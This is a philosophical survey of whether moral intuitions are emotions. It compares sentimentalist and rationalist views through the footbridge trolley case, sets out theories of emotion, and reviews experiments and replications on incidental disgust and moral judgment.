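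Loev also cites experiments in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when they could process it easily. Other experiments found that easy processing produces positive feelings, so these feelings may guide judgments of truth. Loev regards this evidence as preliminary. Easy processing might instead affect the judgment directly and produce the feeling as a side effect.

Loev's theory conflicts with Kauppinen's argument, which relies on a contrast between moral intuitions and unemotional intuitions about logic. If he is right, the contrast is only between strong and mild emotions. Moral intuitions would still be emotions, so this conflict might not matter much by itself.

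The more important question is which emotion the intuition is. When the push seems wrong to someone, Kauppinen would identify her intuition with an emotion such as horror or indignation, which is unpleasant and presents the push as wrong. On Loev's theory, her intuition is a faintly positive feeling that presents the proposition "the push is wrong" as true, and her horror is a separate state. Loev allows that a strong negative reaction may follow once someone accepts a proposition because of such a feeling. This is close to Price's and Reid's view that people first recognise an act as wrong and then have an emotion about it.

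A feeling of truth also explains less of what people do than an emotion does. It would push someone to agree that he ought to give to the beggar, but something else, such as pity, would have to make him give. Both states could occur together, but then the pity would not be the intuition.

A rationalist might therefore accept most of Loev's theory. In a doctoral thesis, Woods also identifies philosophical intuitions with epistemic feelings, but classifies them as intellectual seemings. If a faint feeling of truth can be an intellectual seeming, then showing that every intuition involves such a feeling doesn't show that horror or indignation ever makes an act seem wrong.

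## The rationalist case: intuitions that need no emotion

Rationalists think that pushing the man off the footbridge could seem wrong to someone who felt no horror or indignation. The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues for this by comparing moral intuitions with intuitions about logic. Other rationalists draw on psychology to argue that people reach moral verdicts by fast, unconscious reasoning.

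### Intellectual seemings

Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, begins with a broad class of mental states he calls appearances. One line can look longer than another, a person can seem to remember reading something, and it can seem that a straight line could join any two points. The last of these is an intellectual appearance, because it comes from thinking about the claim rather than from the senses, memory or introspection. Huemer defines an intuition as an intellectual appearance that does not depend on inference from other beliefs.

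Huemer's clearest examples come from logic. If Socrates is a man and all men are inconsiderate, then Socrates is inconsiderate, but it doesn't follow that he is a platypus. We can see this without feeling anything about Socrates. We couldn't learn it from arguments alone, because we would also have to see that those arguments were valid. Huemer concludes that all reasoning depends on intuition, including any reasoning used against intuition.

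Before any argument, it seems true that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Huemer says that such ethical intuitions differ from logical ones only in what they are about. Dabbagh (2018) agrees in *Intuiting Intuition* that a difference in content does not make two intuitions different kinds of mental state.

Kauppinen objects that if a moral intuition were the same attitude as a logical one, it would be hard to explain why moral intuitions move people. Someone who wants it to rain and someone who believes it will rain are thinking of the same thing, but they are disposed to act differently because wanting and believing are different attitudes. He argues that subject matter alone should therefore not give moral intuitions a distinctive feel or the power to motivate.

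But beliefs about different things can affect people very differently. A mother who learns that her bus is late and a mother who learns that her child is hurt both acquire a belief, but only the second is distraught, because she cares about her child. A rationalist can explain the horror at the push in the same way. The push seems wrong to people, and they are horrified because they care about wrongdoing and its victims. On this account, they could have the intuition without the horror.

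Rationalists can draw a further argument from one of Huemer's trolley cases, in which the side track is empty and ends in a pile of sand that will stop the trolley safely. Everyone agrees that the bystander should turn the trolley, and Huemer uses the case to show that some intuitions are clearer than others. It also suggests that clarity does not depend on strong emotion, since the footbridge case is far more disturbing but people agree about it much less. Prinz could reply that people disagree about the footbridge case because their horror at the push competes with their concern for the five, but he would still have to say which emotion makes the sand case so clear.

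### Unconscious reasoning

May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that what feels like a gut reaction is often the result of reasoning. He defines reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of existing ones that serve as reasons, and says this can happen quickly and without awareness. For example, an employee may notice something slightly odd in her boss's manner and suddenly conclude that he is about to fire her. Hume thought that people mistake calm passions for reason, and May replies that they can also mistake unconscious reasoning for passion.

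His evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers change one feature of a story and compare people's verdicts. People judge it worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. They condemn someone who poisons a colleague's coffee much less if she mistook the poison for sugar. They are also more willing to accept harm when it leads to a better outcome. Their verdicts therefore depend on whether someone acted or failed to act, what she intended, and what resulted.

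People often cannot state the principles behind these verdicts. May compares this to grammar, where a native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule it breaks. He gives a similar explanation for why people keep condemning apparently harmless taboo violations after they have run out of arguments. Their reasons may be unconscious, and the reasons they state may be attempts to work out what those were.

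In *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009) trace moral judgments to our "causal-intentional psychology", meaning our ability to work out who caused what and what they intended. They think emotion often follows the judgment, but they conclude only that the evidence does not show that emotion is necessary for moral judgment. Sentimentalists can agree that emotions sometimes follow judgments, which Avramova and Inbar, in *Emotion and moral judgment*, call the least controversial claim about how the two are related. The two sides disagree about whether an emotion ever comes first and makes the act seem wrong.

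### The footbridge case, step by step

On this model, someone who reads the footbridge case goes through steps like these in a moment, without noticing them:

1. She works out what would cause what. The push would make the man fall, the trolley would kill him, his body would stop it, and the five would live.
2. She compares the outcomes. One death is better than five, which counts in favour of pushing.
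3. She notices that the bystander would kill the man by pushing, but would only let the five die by doing nothing.
4. She works out what the bystander intends. His plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so he would be using the man as a means. In the switch case, turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty.
5. She applies a rule against harming someone as a means, even to prevent greater harm, and concludes that the push is wrong.
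6. She is horrified.

May also allows emotion to play a part earlier. A flash of horror might draw the reader's attention to the man and what would happen to him, giving her more facts to reason from. But someone who calmly noticed the same facts would reach the same verdict.

The trapdoor case is a problem for this version of the model. In the study by Greene and his colleagues, people were about twice as likely to approve of dropping the man through a trapdoor as of pushing him. The bystander uses him as a means in both cases, so step 4 cannot explain the difference. May also reports that whether the harm is a means or a side effect has only a weak influence on people's verdicts overall. He can add to the model that people object especially to violence that is up close and personal. That fits the results, but it isn't obvious why anyone's reasoning would contain such a rule, whereas it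 is easy to see why pushing a man would horrify people more than pulling a lever.

The experiments with altered stories also cannot show that horror comes last, because experimenters change a story and record the verdict without observing what happens in between. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) reports that critics of emotional theories point out that a moral judgment requires processing information about agents and their intentions. But horror at the push requires this too, since nobody can be horrified by it without grasping what the bystander would do to the man. A sentimentalist can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and say that they produce horror, in which the push seems wrong, and that the judgment follows.

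The disagreement is about step 5. Huemer argues that no moral belief follows from purely non-moral premises, so steps 1 to 4 are not enough to reach the verdict. The reader also needs something like a moral rule, and Prinz would say that to accept the rule is to have a sentiment against such killing. May answers that a basic moral belief need not rest on any emotion. He adds that people show the same patterns of judgment about dilemmas that often arouse no emotion, such as some about property damage. This is good evidence against a theory that requires an emotion for every moral judgment, but weaker evidence against Prinz's theory, because people have sentiments even while they feel nothing.

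### Can an inference produce an intuition?

Huemer and May cannot both be right about the same verdict. If a reader infers that the push is wrong from a rule she unconsciously believes, then the push seems wrong to her because of another belief, so her verdict isn't an intuition by Huemer's definition. Kauppinen also doesn't count the results of quick unconscious inference as intuitions.

Huemer argues against the suggestion that intuitions are unconsciously inferred from earlier beliefs. He points out that killing one patient for the organs seems wrong even to philosophers whose theory implies that the doctor should do it. Most other people cannot explain why this seems wrong when turning the trolley does not. This shows that the intuition does not come from a theory either group consciously holds, but an unconscious rule could still produce it.

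May's account of reasoning suggests a solution. When a door swings open, its image on the eye changes shape, but the door still looks rectangular. The visual system calculates this without using the viewer's beliefs, so May does not count the calculation as reasoning. If the mind processes the footbridge case in the same way, the result could be an intuition in Huemer's sense, but if the process is more like the employee's conclusion about her boss, the result is an inferred belief. May leaves open whether people believe the rule or are only disposed to think in accordance with it. The verdict would not need an emotion either way, but only the process that resembles vision supports Huemer's claim that there are intellectual intuitions about cases.

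### Intuitions without emotion

Many people who agree that it is unjust to punish someone for another person's crime feel nothing when they consider the claim. If they are having a moral intuition, then not all moral intuitions are emotions.

Kauppinen first replies by dividing moral intuitions into formal and substantive ones. Substantive intuitions are about which things are right or wrong, good or bad, where this isn't true by definition. Formal intuitions don't depend on any such view. One example is that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Even someone who thought that nothing was really good could accept this, since it is a point about comparison and holds for "bigger" as well as "better". Kauppinen agrees that formal intuitions are unemotional and says that only substantive ones are emotions.

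This deals with claims about the logic of "better", but not with the claims about unjust punishment or about enjoyment being better than suffering. Those two claims are substantive, because a person who thought that nothing was good or unjust would deny them.

For these cases, Kauppinen argues that a sentiment can show itself in different ways. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream may be delighted while eating it, feel only a slight preference when choosing a flavour, or just drift towards the freezer in a supermarket. Disapproval of violence may likewise show itself as indignation at a beating or as a calm passion. Kauppinen thinks the calm passion is still an intuition because it presents the act as wrong.

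Kauppinen thinks he may no longer feel even the calm passion after reading the footbridge case so many times. A person without that passion may still have what Kauppinen calls an intuitive attraction to believe that the act is wrong. The attraction has to come from a sentiment that would make the act seem wrong to that person in other circumstances. It is not an intuition, and Kauppinen thinks it gives him less reason than an intuition would to believe that the push is wrong.

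Familiarity explains the footbridge example well, since emotions often fade with repetition. It explains less well why someone reading a case for the first time might reach a calm verdict. Kauppinen would then have to say that the reader has a calm passion or an attraction based on an old sentiment, and independent evidence for either may be hard to find.

### Mr Jaded

Hutton considers an imaginary teacher, Mr Jaded, who has dealt with rude pupils for years. He always recognises rudeness but cannot say what all rude behaviour has in common, so he doesn't seem to be applying a principle. He used to get angry, but now he reports no emotion and calmly sends the offenders to the headteacher. He therefore seems to have moral experiences without emotions.

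Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded may have emotions he doesn't notice. Psychologists can show someone a picture of a spider for about 25 milliseconds, followed by a neutral picture, so that she is not aware of having seen the spider. She may frown and sweat, and her heart may speed up, but people in such experiments often report no feeling. These hidden reactions can also influence judgments of value, such as how much a drink is worth. Hutton says researchers could test a real Mr Jaded for bodily reactions and brain activity typical of anger or dislike.

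Alternatively, he suggests that Mr Jaded infers that a remark is rude. Mr Jaded may know principles that he has never learned to put into words, or he may compare each new remark with ones he remembers from when rudeness still made him angry. His verdict would then be an inferred belief rather than a moral experience.

This second suggestion helps May, because if unconscious inference explains Mr Jaded's quick and confident verdicts, it might explain verdicts on the footbridge case too. Hutton can answer this objection for his main examples. Fred's verdict on slavery contradicts the principles he can state, and Pius has always condemned unmarried couples, so a comparison with past cases would lead him to condemn his neighbours. But most people who read the footbridge case are not utilitarians and have condemned many killings before, so comparison with those killings could explain their verdict.

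### Emotion as an accompaniment

Kauppinen accepts that intuitions about logic are unemotional, so an opponent can say that moral intuitions are unemotional too, and that emotions merely accompany them. Kauppinen gives a modest reply and a bold one.

The modest reply is that emotions constitute some substantive moral intuitions, even if others are intellectual. He suspects that intuitions about particular cases are emotional and that any intellectual ones are about general principles. He admits that this division is untidy, but it would still give emotions a basic role in moral knowledge.

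The rationalist could still say that whenever someone is horrified by the push, she also has a separate intellectual seeming that it is wrong. Hutton would call this extra state redundant, because the horror already presents the push as bad. But this argument is weaker for anyone who accepts intellectual seemings about moral principles. If moral claims can seem true without emotion, the rationalist can say that the emotional presentation is the redundant one, and simplicity then favours neither side.

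Kauppinen's bold reply depends on what wrongness is:

1. Some properties, such as being disgusting or funny, are response-dependent.
2. A person can believe that something has such a property because others say so, but it cannot appear to her to have the property unless she has the response herself.
3. Wrongness is response-dependent. Perhaps an act is wrong if and only if anyone who successfully took the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it, unless there was a sufficient excuse.
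4. So an act cannot appear wrong to someone unless she disapproves of it.

He contrasts this with danger, which he takes to be just a risk of harm. A path can seem dangerous to a hiker who isn't afraid, but a joke cannot seem funny to her unless it amuses her at least a little.

If the argument works, only the emotion could present the act as wrong, so it does not just accompany the intuition. But Huemer thinks that moral properties are objective, so he would reject step 3. Someone who accepts step 3 can still doubt that step 2 applies to wrongness. On Kauppinen's definition, whether the push is wrong depends on what people would endorse from an impartial standpoint. It could strike a reader, without any inference, that people would endorse disapproving of the push from that standpoint, even if she felt no disapproval herself. Kauppinen could reply that the wrongness itself would still not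 appear to her. That is plausible for humour, but for wrongness it is what rationalists dispute.

### What would count against the sentimentalist view?

Together, these replies can protect the sentimentalist from almost any counterexample. If an act seems wrong to someone who reports no feeling, the sentimentalist can say that the person may have a calm passion. If instruments detect no emotion, the person may have an intuitive attraction or may have inferred the verdict. If neither explanation is plausible, the intuition may be one of the intellectual ones. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but a sentimentalist who chooses among them only after seeing the result has not made a testable claim.

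Rationalists can be just as flexible. They can say that an emotion that comes before the verdict directed attention, and that one that comes afterwards is a consequence of the verdict. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns that researchers often draw conclusions that the standard methods cannot support, since an emotion could be present without helping to produce the judgment.

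May argues that sentimentalists can't reply by using "emotion" for whatever states make up unconscious reasoning, because doing so gives up sentimentalism. A calm passion must therefore differ from a belief in some way researchers could detect, such as a bodily change or a pull to act that the person's other desires don't explain.

With that limit, the claim that all substantive moral intuitions are emotions is testable. Researchers could give people unfamiliar cases in which an act seems wrong to them although their own principles permit it. The conflict would be evidence that they were reporting an intuition and not a considered belief, and the unfamiliarity would make it less likely that their emotions had faded or that they were comparing the case with past ones. The researchers would first have to show that their measures could detect mild emotions in the same people. If many of these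 people then showed no sign of emotion while the acts still seemed wrong to them, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

Kauppinen's modest claim would survive this result, since he allows that some intuitions are intellectual. It would be harder to defend if acts such as the push seemed just as wrong to people after their emotions had been greatly reduced, with their attention and reasoning unchanged. Emotions would then appear to add nothing, even in the cases where sentimentalists think they matter most. If the push stopped seeming wrong to these people, that would count against the rationalist instead. Studies of induced emotion and of patients with blunted emotions come closest to this comparison, but most record people's verdicts, not how the act seems to them.

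## Feeling, appraisal or perception: which theory of emotion the view needs

Kauppinen's argument assumes that emotions present things as being a certain way, and not every theory of emotion allows this. Suppose Anna reads a version of the footbridge case in which the bystander pushes the man. She is indignant, and the push seems wrong to her. Her indignation can be her intuition only if it is about the push, presents the push as wrong, and doesn't depend on a prior belief that the push is wrong.

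### Bodily feelings

William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. On his theory, Anna imagines the push, her heart speeds up and her muscles tense, and her awareness of these changes is her indignation. James thought that we are afraid because we tremble and angry because we strike, which is the reverse of the common-sense order.

But a feeling of one's own racing heart is about the heart, not about a man on a bridge, so it can't be mistaken about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can justify their anger, for instance by citing someone's insulting tone, but not a sensation such as the taste of chocolate. In 1929 Walter Cannon objected that fear and anger involve the same changes in the internal organs. Researchers still disagree about how much bodily changes differ between emotions, but if Cannon was right, Anna could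 not even tell an outrage from a threat by her bodily feeling.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio revived James's approach and added that brain areas monitoring the body can become active as if the body had changed. This helps explain how someone can have an emotion while her pulse stays steady, but the feeling would still concern only her own body.

Anna could use such a feeling as a sign that the push is wrong. *No Need to Get Emotional?* treats emotions as heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. A person who feels guilty may conclude that she did wrong without considering everything that bears on her action. Anna might likewise move from "this outrages me" to "this is wrong". But if her outrage is only a bodily feeling, she also needs an assumption about what such feelings indicate. She would then be inferring that the push is wrong, with the feeling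 as her evidence, and the feeling would not itself be an intuition.

### Prinz's repair

Prinz agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, but in *Gut Reactions* (2004) he denies that they represent those changes. Pineda (2012) explains one of his reasons: fear often makes us run from whatever frightened us, and it would make little sense to run because of a change in our own bodies. Prinz calls emotions embodied appraisals. Applied to Anna, his account goes like this:

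1. Imagining the push changes her body in a characteristic way, and she perceives the changes.
2. Perceptions of this kind have the function of detecting a certain sort of situation, such as an offence.
3. A mental state represents what it has the function of detecting.
4. So her perception represents an offence, although what she literally perceives is her body.

Similarly, a fuel gauge's needle responds to an electric current, but its function is to show how much petrol is left. On this view, Anna's indignation can be mistaken, for example if she misread the story and the bystander was trying to pull the man back. Two emotions can also involve the same bodily changes and represent different things, which answers Cannon's objection.

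Prinz takes the contents of emotions from the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who assigned each emotion a "core relational theme", a way in which a situation can matter to a person. *Gut Reactions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the theme for anger as "a demeaning offense against me and mine". The bystander has not offended Anna or anyone close to her, so unless Anna's indignation is a mistake, it must have a different content from ordinary anger.

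Kauppinen summarises an evolutionary hypothesis by the psychologist Michael Tomasello that suggests a function for indignation. Early humans who hunted together came to resent partners who failed to do their part or took too much of the food. Later, when groups competed with one another, people learned to react from the group's point of view, so that indignation includes a sense that any of "us" would feel it. If this is right, indignation might have the function of detecting breaches of the group's norms. That would cover the case of a stranger on a bridge, but what breaches a group's norms is not always wrong. A relativist like Prinz may be able to accept this, but a sentimentalist who thinks a whole society can be mistaken about slavery can't.

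Prinz himself gave up the appeal to functions. In *An Enactivist Theory of Emotional Content* (2017), Shargel and Prinz argue that this appeal makes the body dispensable, because a judgment without bodily feeling could have the same function and so represent the same thing. They now hold that fear presents a situation as something to escape, and that the body's preparation for escape helps make escape possible. By analogy, Anna's indignation would present the push as something to stop or punish. But people still ask whether what they fear is really dangerous, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether theories like this can make sense of their asking. Anna can likewise ask whether the push really was wrong, so the new account removes what sentimentalists most needed from the old one, the idea that an emotion can be accurate or mistaken about its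 object.

### Judgments

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with evaluative judgments. On a common reading of their view, to be angry with someone is to judge that he has wronged you, so Anna's indignation would be her judgment that the bystander wronged the man. This gives the emotion the right content, but if her indignation is her belief that he acted wrongly, it can't also be the source of that belief.

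Recalcitrant emotions, which persist against a person's own judgment, provide an argument against the theory that emotions are judgments. If the utilitarian's indignation were a judgment that the push is wrong, she would be contradicting herself, just as she would if her intuition were a belief. Nussbaum accepts that people with recalcitrant emotions hold contradictory judgments. Bennett Helm and others reply that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to them. Someone who believes both that her flight leaves at noon and that it doesn't has reason to check the timetable, but someone who fears flying while believing it is safe has already made up her mind about the danger.

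There are also judgments without emotions. Deonna and Teroni, in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, point out that someone can judge that living in Tokyo is dangerous without being afraid of living there. They add that infants and animals seem to have emotions but may be unable to make judgments. Solomon answered such objections by saying that the relevant judgments contain desires, and Nussbaum by saying that they are dynamic and need no language. These replies stretch "judgment" to cover almost anything an emotion might involve, so the theory no longer tells us much.

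Robert Roberts offers a weaker version. He thinks an emotion is a construal, an impression of how things are that depends on what the person cares about. A father who fears that a fire will hurt his daughter construes the fire as dangerous because he wants her to be safe. The utilitarian could construe the push as wrong without accepting that it is, so she would not contradict herself. Deonna and Teroni object that even a construal requires the concept of the relevant value, whereas infants have emotions without such concepts. The objection is serious for a general theory of emotion, but it matters less here because anyone who can follow the footbridge case has the concept of wrongness.

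### Appraisals

Most psychologists who study appraisals treat them as causes of emotions. Lazarus distinguished six things that an appraisal assesses, and Anna's indignation might involve an assessment of each.

| What the appraisal assesses | Anna's case |
|---|---|
| Whether the event matters to her goals | It does, because she cares about people's lives |
| Whether it helps or hinders those goals | It kills a man, though it saves five |
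| Which part of her identity or values is involved | Her moral values |
| Who deserves blame or credit | The bystander deserves blame |
| Whether she can cope with it | She can do nothing about it |
| What she expects to happen next | Nothing will bring the man back |

Klaus Scherer and his colleagues divided the process further, into sixteen checks in four groups. The groups concern an event's relevance, its consequences, the person's ability to cope with it, and its significance in light of norms.

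If one of these checks classifies the push as a violation before Anna feels anything, the check seems to be the intuition and the feeling a by-product. That would be very close to Reid's view that a moral judgment comes first and brings the feeling with it, and to May's model of fast unconscious reasoning.

Lazarus would still call the appraisal emotional, since he thought it was part of the emotion as well as its cause. He compared it to the germs in a disease. But a rationalist can accept this, as long as the unfelt part of the emotion, rather than the feeling, presents the push as wrong.

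A better reply for sentimentalists is that an intuition is a way things consciously seem to someone, so an unconscious check may cause an intuition but can't be one. The push might begin to seem wrong to Anna only when she feels indignant. The order of events is also less certain than the theory suggests, because much of the evidence comes from people's own reports. Critics say these reports show what people think makes an emotion appropriate rather than what caused it.

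Some philosophers also think we have emotions in response to values we are already aware of. Müller (2021) defends this view in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*. One of his arguments is that we can ask for someone's reasons for being angry, but it makes no sense to ask for her reasons for apprehending something. If he is right, the push seems wrong to Anna before she is indignant, so her indignation isn't her intuition. But this would not establish rationalism, because the earlier awareness could itself be a feeling.

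### Perceptions of value

Perceptualists hold that emotions present values much as sense experiences present colours and shapes. Sabine Döring gives the example of someone indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. Her indignation presents the punishment as unjust, in the same way that the visual experience of a cat on a mat presents the cat as being there. This is almost exactly what Kauppinen and Hutton say about moral intuitions, though Kauppinen rejects the word "perception". Christine Tappolet adds that emotions, like sense experiences, arise automatically and do not require concepts. On this theory, the utilitarian's indignation resembles an optical illusion that persists after the viewer has learned the truth.

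Michael Brady objects to perceptualism by pointing to recalcitrant emotions, which persist despite a person's contrary judgment. He argues that it is irrational to fear a house spider one judges harmless, but not to go on seeing an optical illusion. His objection also threatens the sentimentalist account of intuitions. An intuition that conflicts with a person's beliefs doesn't make her irrational, so if a recalcitrant emotion always does, intuitions are not emotions. But it is far from obvious that a utilitarian's indignation at a killing she judges right is irrational in the way that a fear of house spiders is.

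In *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion*, Milona answers Brady by claiming that reasons for and against emotions are really reasons to intend to do something. A reason to be at work this evening is likewise a reason to go there, or to intend to go, because being somewhere isn't a response to anything. Milona thinks we have reasons of this kind for sense experiences too. The person who fears spiders would then have a reason to work on her fear, as someone with a blurred view has a reason to put on her glasses. This preserves the comparison with perception, but it oddly implies that the bystander's act is not, strictly speaking, a reason for Anna to be indignant, and is at most a reason for her to intend something.

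Deonna and Teroni add that there is no sense organ for value, and that what we feel depends on what we want in a way that what we see does not. They give most weight to the fact that an emotion needs another mental state to supply its object. Anna must read about the push or imagine it before she can be indignant at it, whereas nobody needs prior access to a tomato's redness to see it. This counts against calling emotions perceptions, but not against calling them intuitions, since a person must also understand a case before having an intuition about it.

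### Attitudes

Deonna and Teroni's own theory starts from the difference between belief and supposition. If one person believes that John speaks Swahili and another merely supposes it, the content is the same. But the belief is correct only if John does speak Swahili, because to believe something is to take it to be true. The believer need not also represent the proposition as true. They think emotions work the same way. Anger is a felt readiness of the body to retaliate, and this attitude is correct only if its object is offensive. On their view, the content of Anna's indignation is just the push, and the negative evaluation belongs to her attitude.

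They argue that this fits the way we talk. If Maria is amused by a remark that irritates Michelle, they seem to have different attitudes to the same thing. Maurice has heard Barbara's excellent joke a hundred times. He still thinks it is funny, but it no longer amuses him, so his attitude has changed even though the joke is the same. Kauppinen may be in the same position as Maurice with the footbridge case.

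In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona (2021) replies with parallel cases from the senses. Cassandra hears the same approaching ambulance that Benny sees, but her experience also contains sounds and his contains colours. Maria and Michelle could similarly represent the same remark as having different values. Milona also imagines Kunal, who sees Melinda's new red car and later, while out cycling, still believes it is red. It would be silly to conclude that seeing the car never involved representing it as red. Likewise, Maurice once represented the joke as funny through both amusement and belief, and now does so only through belief.

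These replies show that perceptualists can account for how we talk, but not that Deonna and Teroni are wrong. Grzankowski finds the main arguments on both sides inadequate and thinks empirical evidence could decide between the two views.

Milona raises a deeper objection to Deonna and Teroni's theory. They deny that a bodily feeling is a mere sign of value, as smoke is a sign of fire. But they describe it as a feeling of being ready to act, and Milona doubts that this amounts to experiencing anything as offensive, even if readiness to retaliate is always the correct response to an offence. Anna's case adds to the doubt, because she has nobody to retaliate against and the same readiness could accompany her reaction to an insult. Deonna and Teroni could drop the appeal to the body and say that indignation just is a felt way of taking something as wrong, but then they would no longer explain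 what the attitude consists in.

### Why should this feeling represent wrongness?

Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, raise a more general version of this problem. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field, steering them down into the oxygen-poor water where they thrive. A mechanical account explains this movement completely, and saying that the structures represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety adds nothing to it. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that we should attribute a representation only where doing so helps to explain something.

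The same doubt applies to Anna's indignation. The story, her concern for human life, her bodily reaction and her tendency to call such acts wrong may together explain everything she does. It is also unclear why her feeling should represent wrongness rather than harm, a broken norm or a threat to cooperation. If she has learned to treat the feeling as a sign of wrongness, its content would come from her moral beliefs, just as a red flag means danger only because people give it that meaning.

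Perceptualists often answer that nobody can describe what anger is like without mentioning being wronged. Demian Whiting disagrees, finding only an unpleasant, edgy sensation in fear and nothing that represents danger. Milona replies that someone may fear losing his job without feeling edgy if he knows he can do nothing about it now. Even if Milona is right about what emotions are like, describing an experience as one of being wronged doesn't explain how it came to have that content.

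Sentimentalists could follow Roberts and say that Anna's indignation is a felt construal of the push as wrong. It would then get its content from her concept of wrongness, just as an intellectual seeming would. The emotion could not explain how she acquired that concept, which would disappoint sentimentalists who want emotions to be the source of all moral thought. But it could still be the source of her belief about this push, which is all that the claim about intuitions requires. Her feeling would also have to help make the push seem wrong, or the construal would just be an intellectual seeming.

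| Theory | Content of Anna's indignation | Could it ground her belief that the push is wrong? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily feeling (James, Damasio) | Changes in her own body | Only as a sign from which she infers it | The emotion isn't about the push |
| Embodied appraisal (Prinz in 2004) | An offence | Yes, if its function is to detect wrongs | Its function may be to detect something else |
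| Judgment (Solomon, Nussbaum) | That the push is wrong | No, because it already is that belief | Recalcitrant emotions become contradictions |
| Construal (Roberts) | The push as wrong | Yes | Emotion presupposes the concept of wrongness |
| Appraisal (Lazarus, Scherer) | How the push bears on her concerns and norms | Yes, but perhaps without the feeling | Little may separate it from rationalism |
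| Perception (Tappolet, Döring) | The push as wrong | Yes, if emotions justify beliefs as sight does | No agreed account of how feelings represent values |
| Attitude (Deonna and Teroni) | The push alone | Perhaps, though wrongness is not in its content | Readiness to act may not be an experience of value |

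## Experiments that change or measure feeling during moral judgment

If Anna's indignation at the push is her intuition, the push should seem less wrong to her as her indignation fades. Psychologists have tested something close to this prediction by changing or measuring what healthy people feel while they judge cases described to them.

### Incidental and integral emotion

Someone who smells rotting fish while reading the footbridge case may feel disgust at the smell, which is an incidental emotion, and horror at the push, which is an integral one. Sentimentalists identify intuitions only with integral emotions, but most of the experiments have manipulated incidental ones.

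This is because an experimenter who wanted to make readers angrier about a theft would have to tell them something that made it look worse, such as that the victim was poor, and that fact alone could change their verdict. May says that his anger at someone who stole his wallet would come with the belief that the thief had no justification, so it is hard to tell whether the anger or the belief leads him to condemn the theft. Landy and Goodwin (2015) add in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that disgust suits such experiments better than anger because insects or faeces can arouse it when nobody has done anything wrong.

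### A trigger word for disgust

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 volunteers chosen because they were easy to hypnotise. They told some to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take" and the others whenever they read "often", and told everyone to forget the instruction. The volunteers then read six stories of wrongdoing, three with their trigger word and three with the other word. For example, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

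Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 volunteers who had forgotten the instruction. These volunteers rated the wrongness of the misdeeds on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 73.9 when the trigger word was present and 64.7 when it was absent (r = .34, a medium-sized effect). In a second experiment with 63 people, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, and the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests. The word did not significantly change their opinions of unrelated things such as shopping malls, so it did not simply make them more negative about everything. But in a story about stealing library books, the word made the theft more disgusting to them without making them condemn it more.

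The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student representative, chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. On average, readers rated the wrongness of his actions at 2.7 without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. One wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something", and another could say only that what he did was wrong.

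An average of 14 out of 100 is mild condemnation at most, but a reader might have had the impression that Dan was doing something wrong and then largely dismissed it, as the utilitarian does at the footbridge. In that case, her disgust would have become attached to Dan and made an innocent act seem wrong, as a sentimentalist would expect. Alternatively, she may have noticed that she felt sick and inferred that Dan must be scheming. We can't tell from her rating which of these happened.

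It is also unclear whether disgust has a special effect on moral judgment. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly.

### Bad smells and clean hands

In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues published four experiments with more ordinary sources of disgust. As Landy and Goodwin describe them, participants smelled "fart spray", sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience or watched a man search a filthy toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. The smell made people's moral judgments harsher. The desk, the memory and the film did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies. In a pilot study, plunging an arm into a gooey substance had no effect,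 perhaps because the participants knew exactly why they felt disgusted and discounted the feeling.

Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), in *With a Clean Conscience*, then tested whether cleanliness makes people more lenient. In one experiment, students made sentences from scrambled words, half of them using words such as "pure" and "washed". In the other, everyone watched the toilet scene, and half then washed their hands. In both experiments, the "clean" group judged six acts less severely, including keeping the money in a lost wallet, though in the first the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The clean words also had no detectable effect on the students' reported emotions, so even if the first experiment's result is sound, it is weak evidence about emotion.

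Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with several times as many people and found no effect. Schnall, in *Clean Data*, replied that so many of the new participants had chosen the most severe ratings that the scale could have hidden a difference. Results since then have been mixed. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists three failures, three successes and one inconclusive result. One of the successes found the effect only among people who put little effort into the task, and FORRT lists two later attempts to repeat that finding, both of which failed.

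### Fifty studies together

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished. The full set of studies they collected had 5,102 participants. They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

d = (average severity with disgust − average severity without it) / standard deviation

Across all the studies, disgusted participants judged more harshly by an average of d = 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. A typical disgusted participant was therefore harsher than about 54% of the undisgusted ones, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

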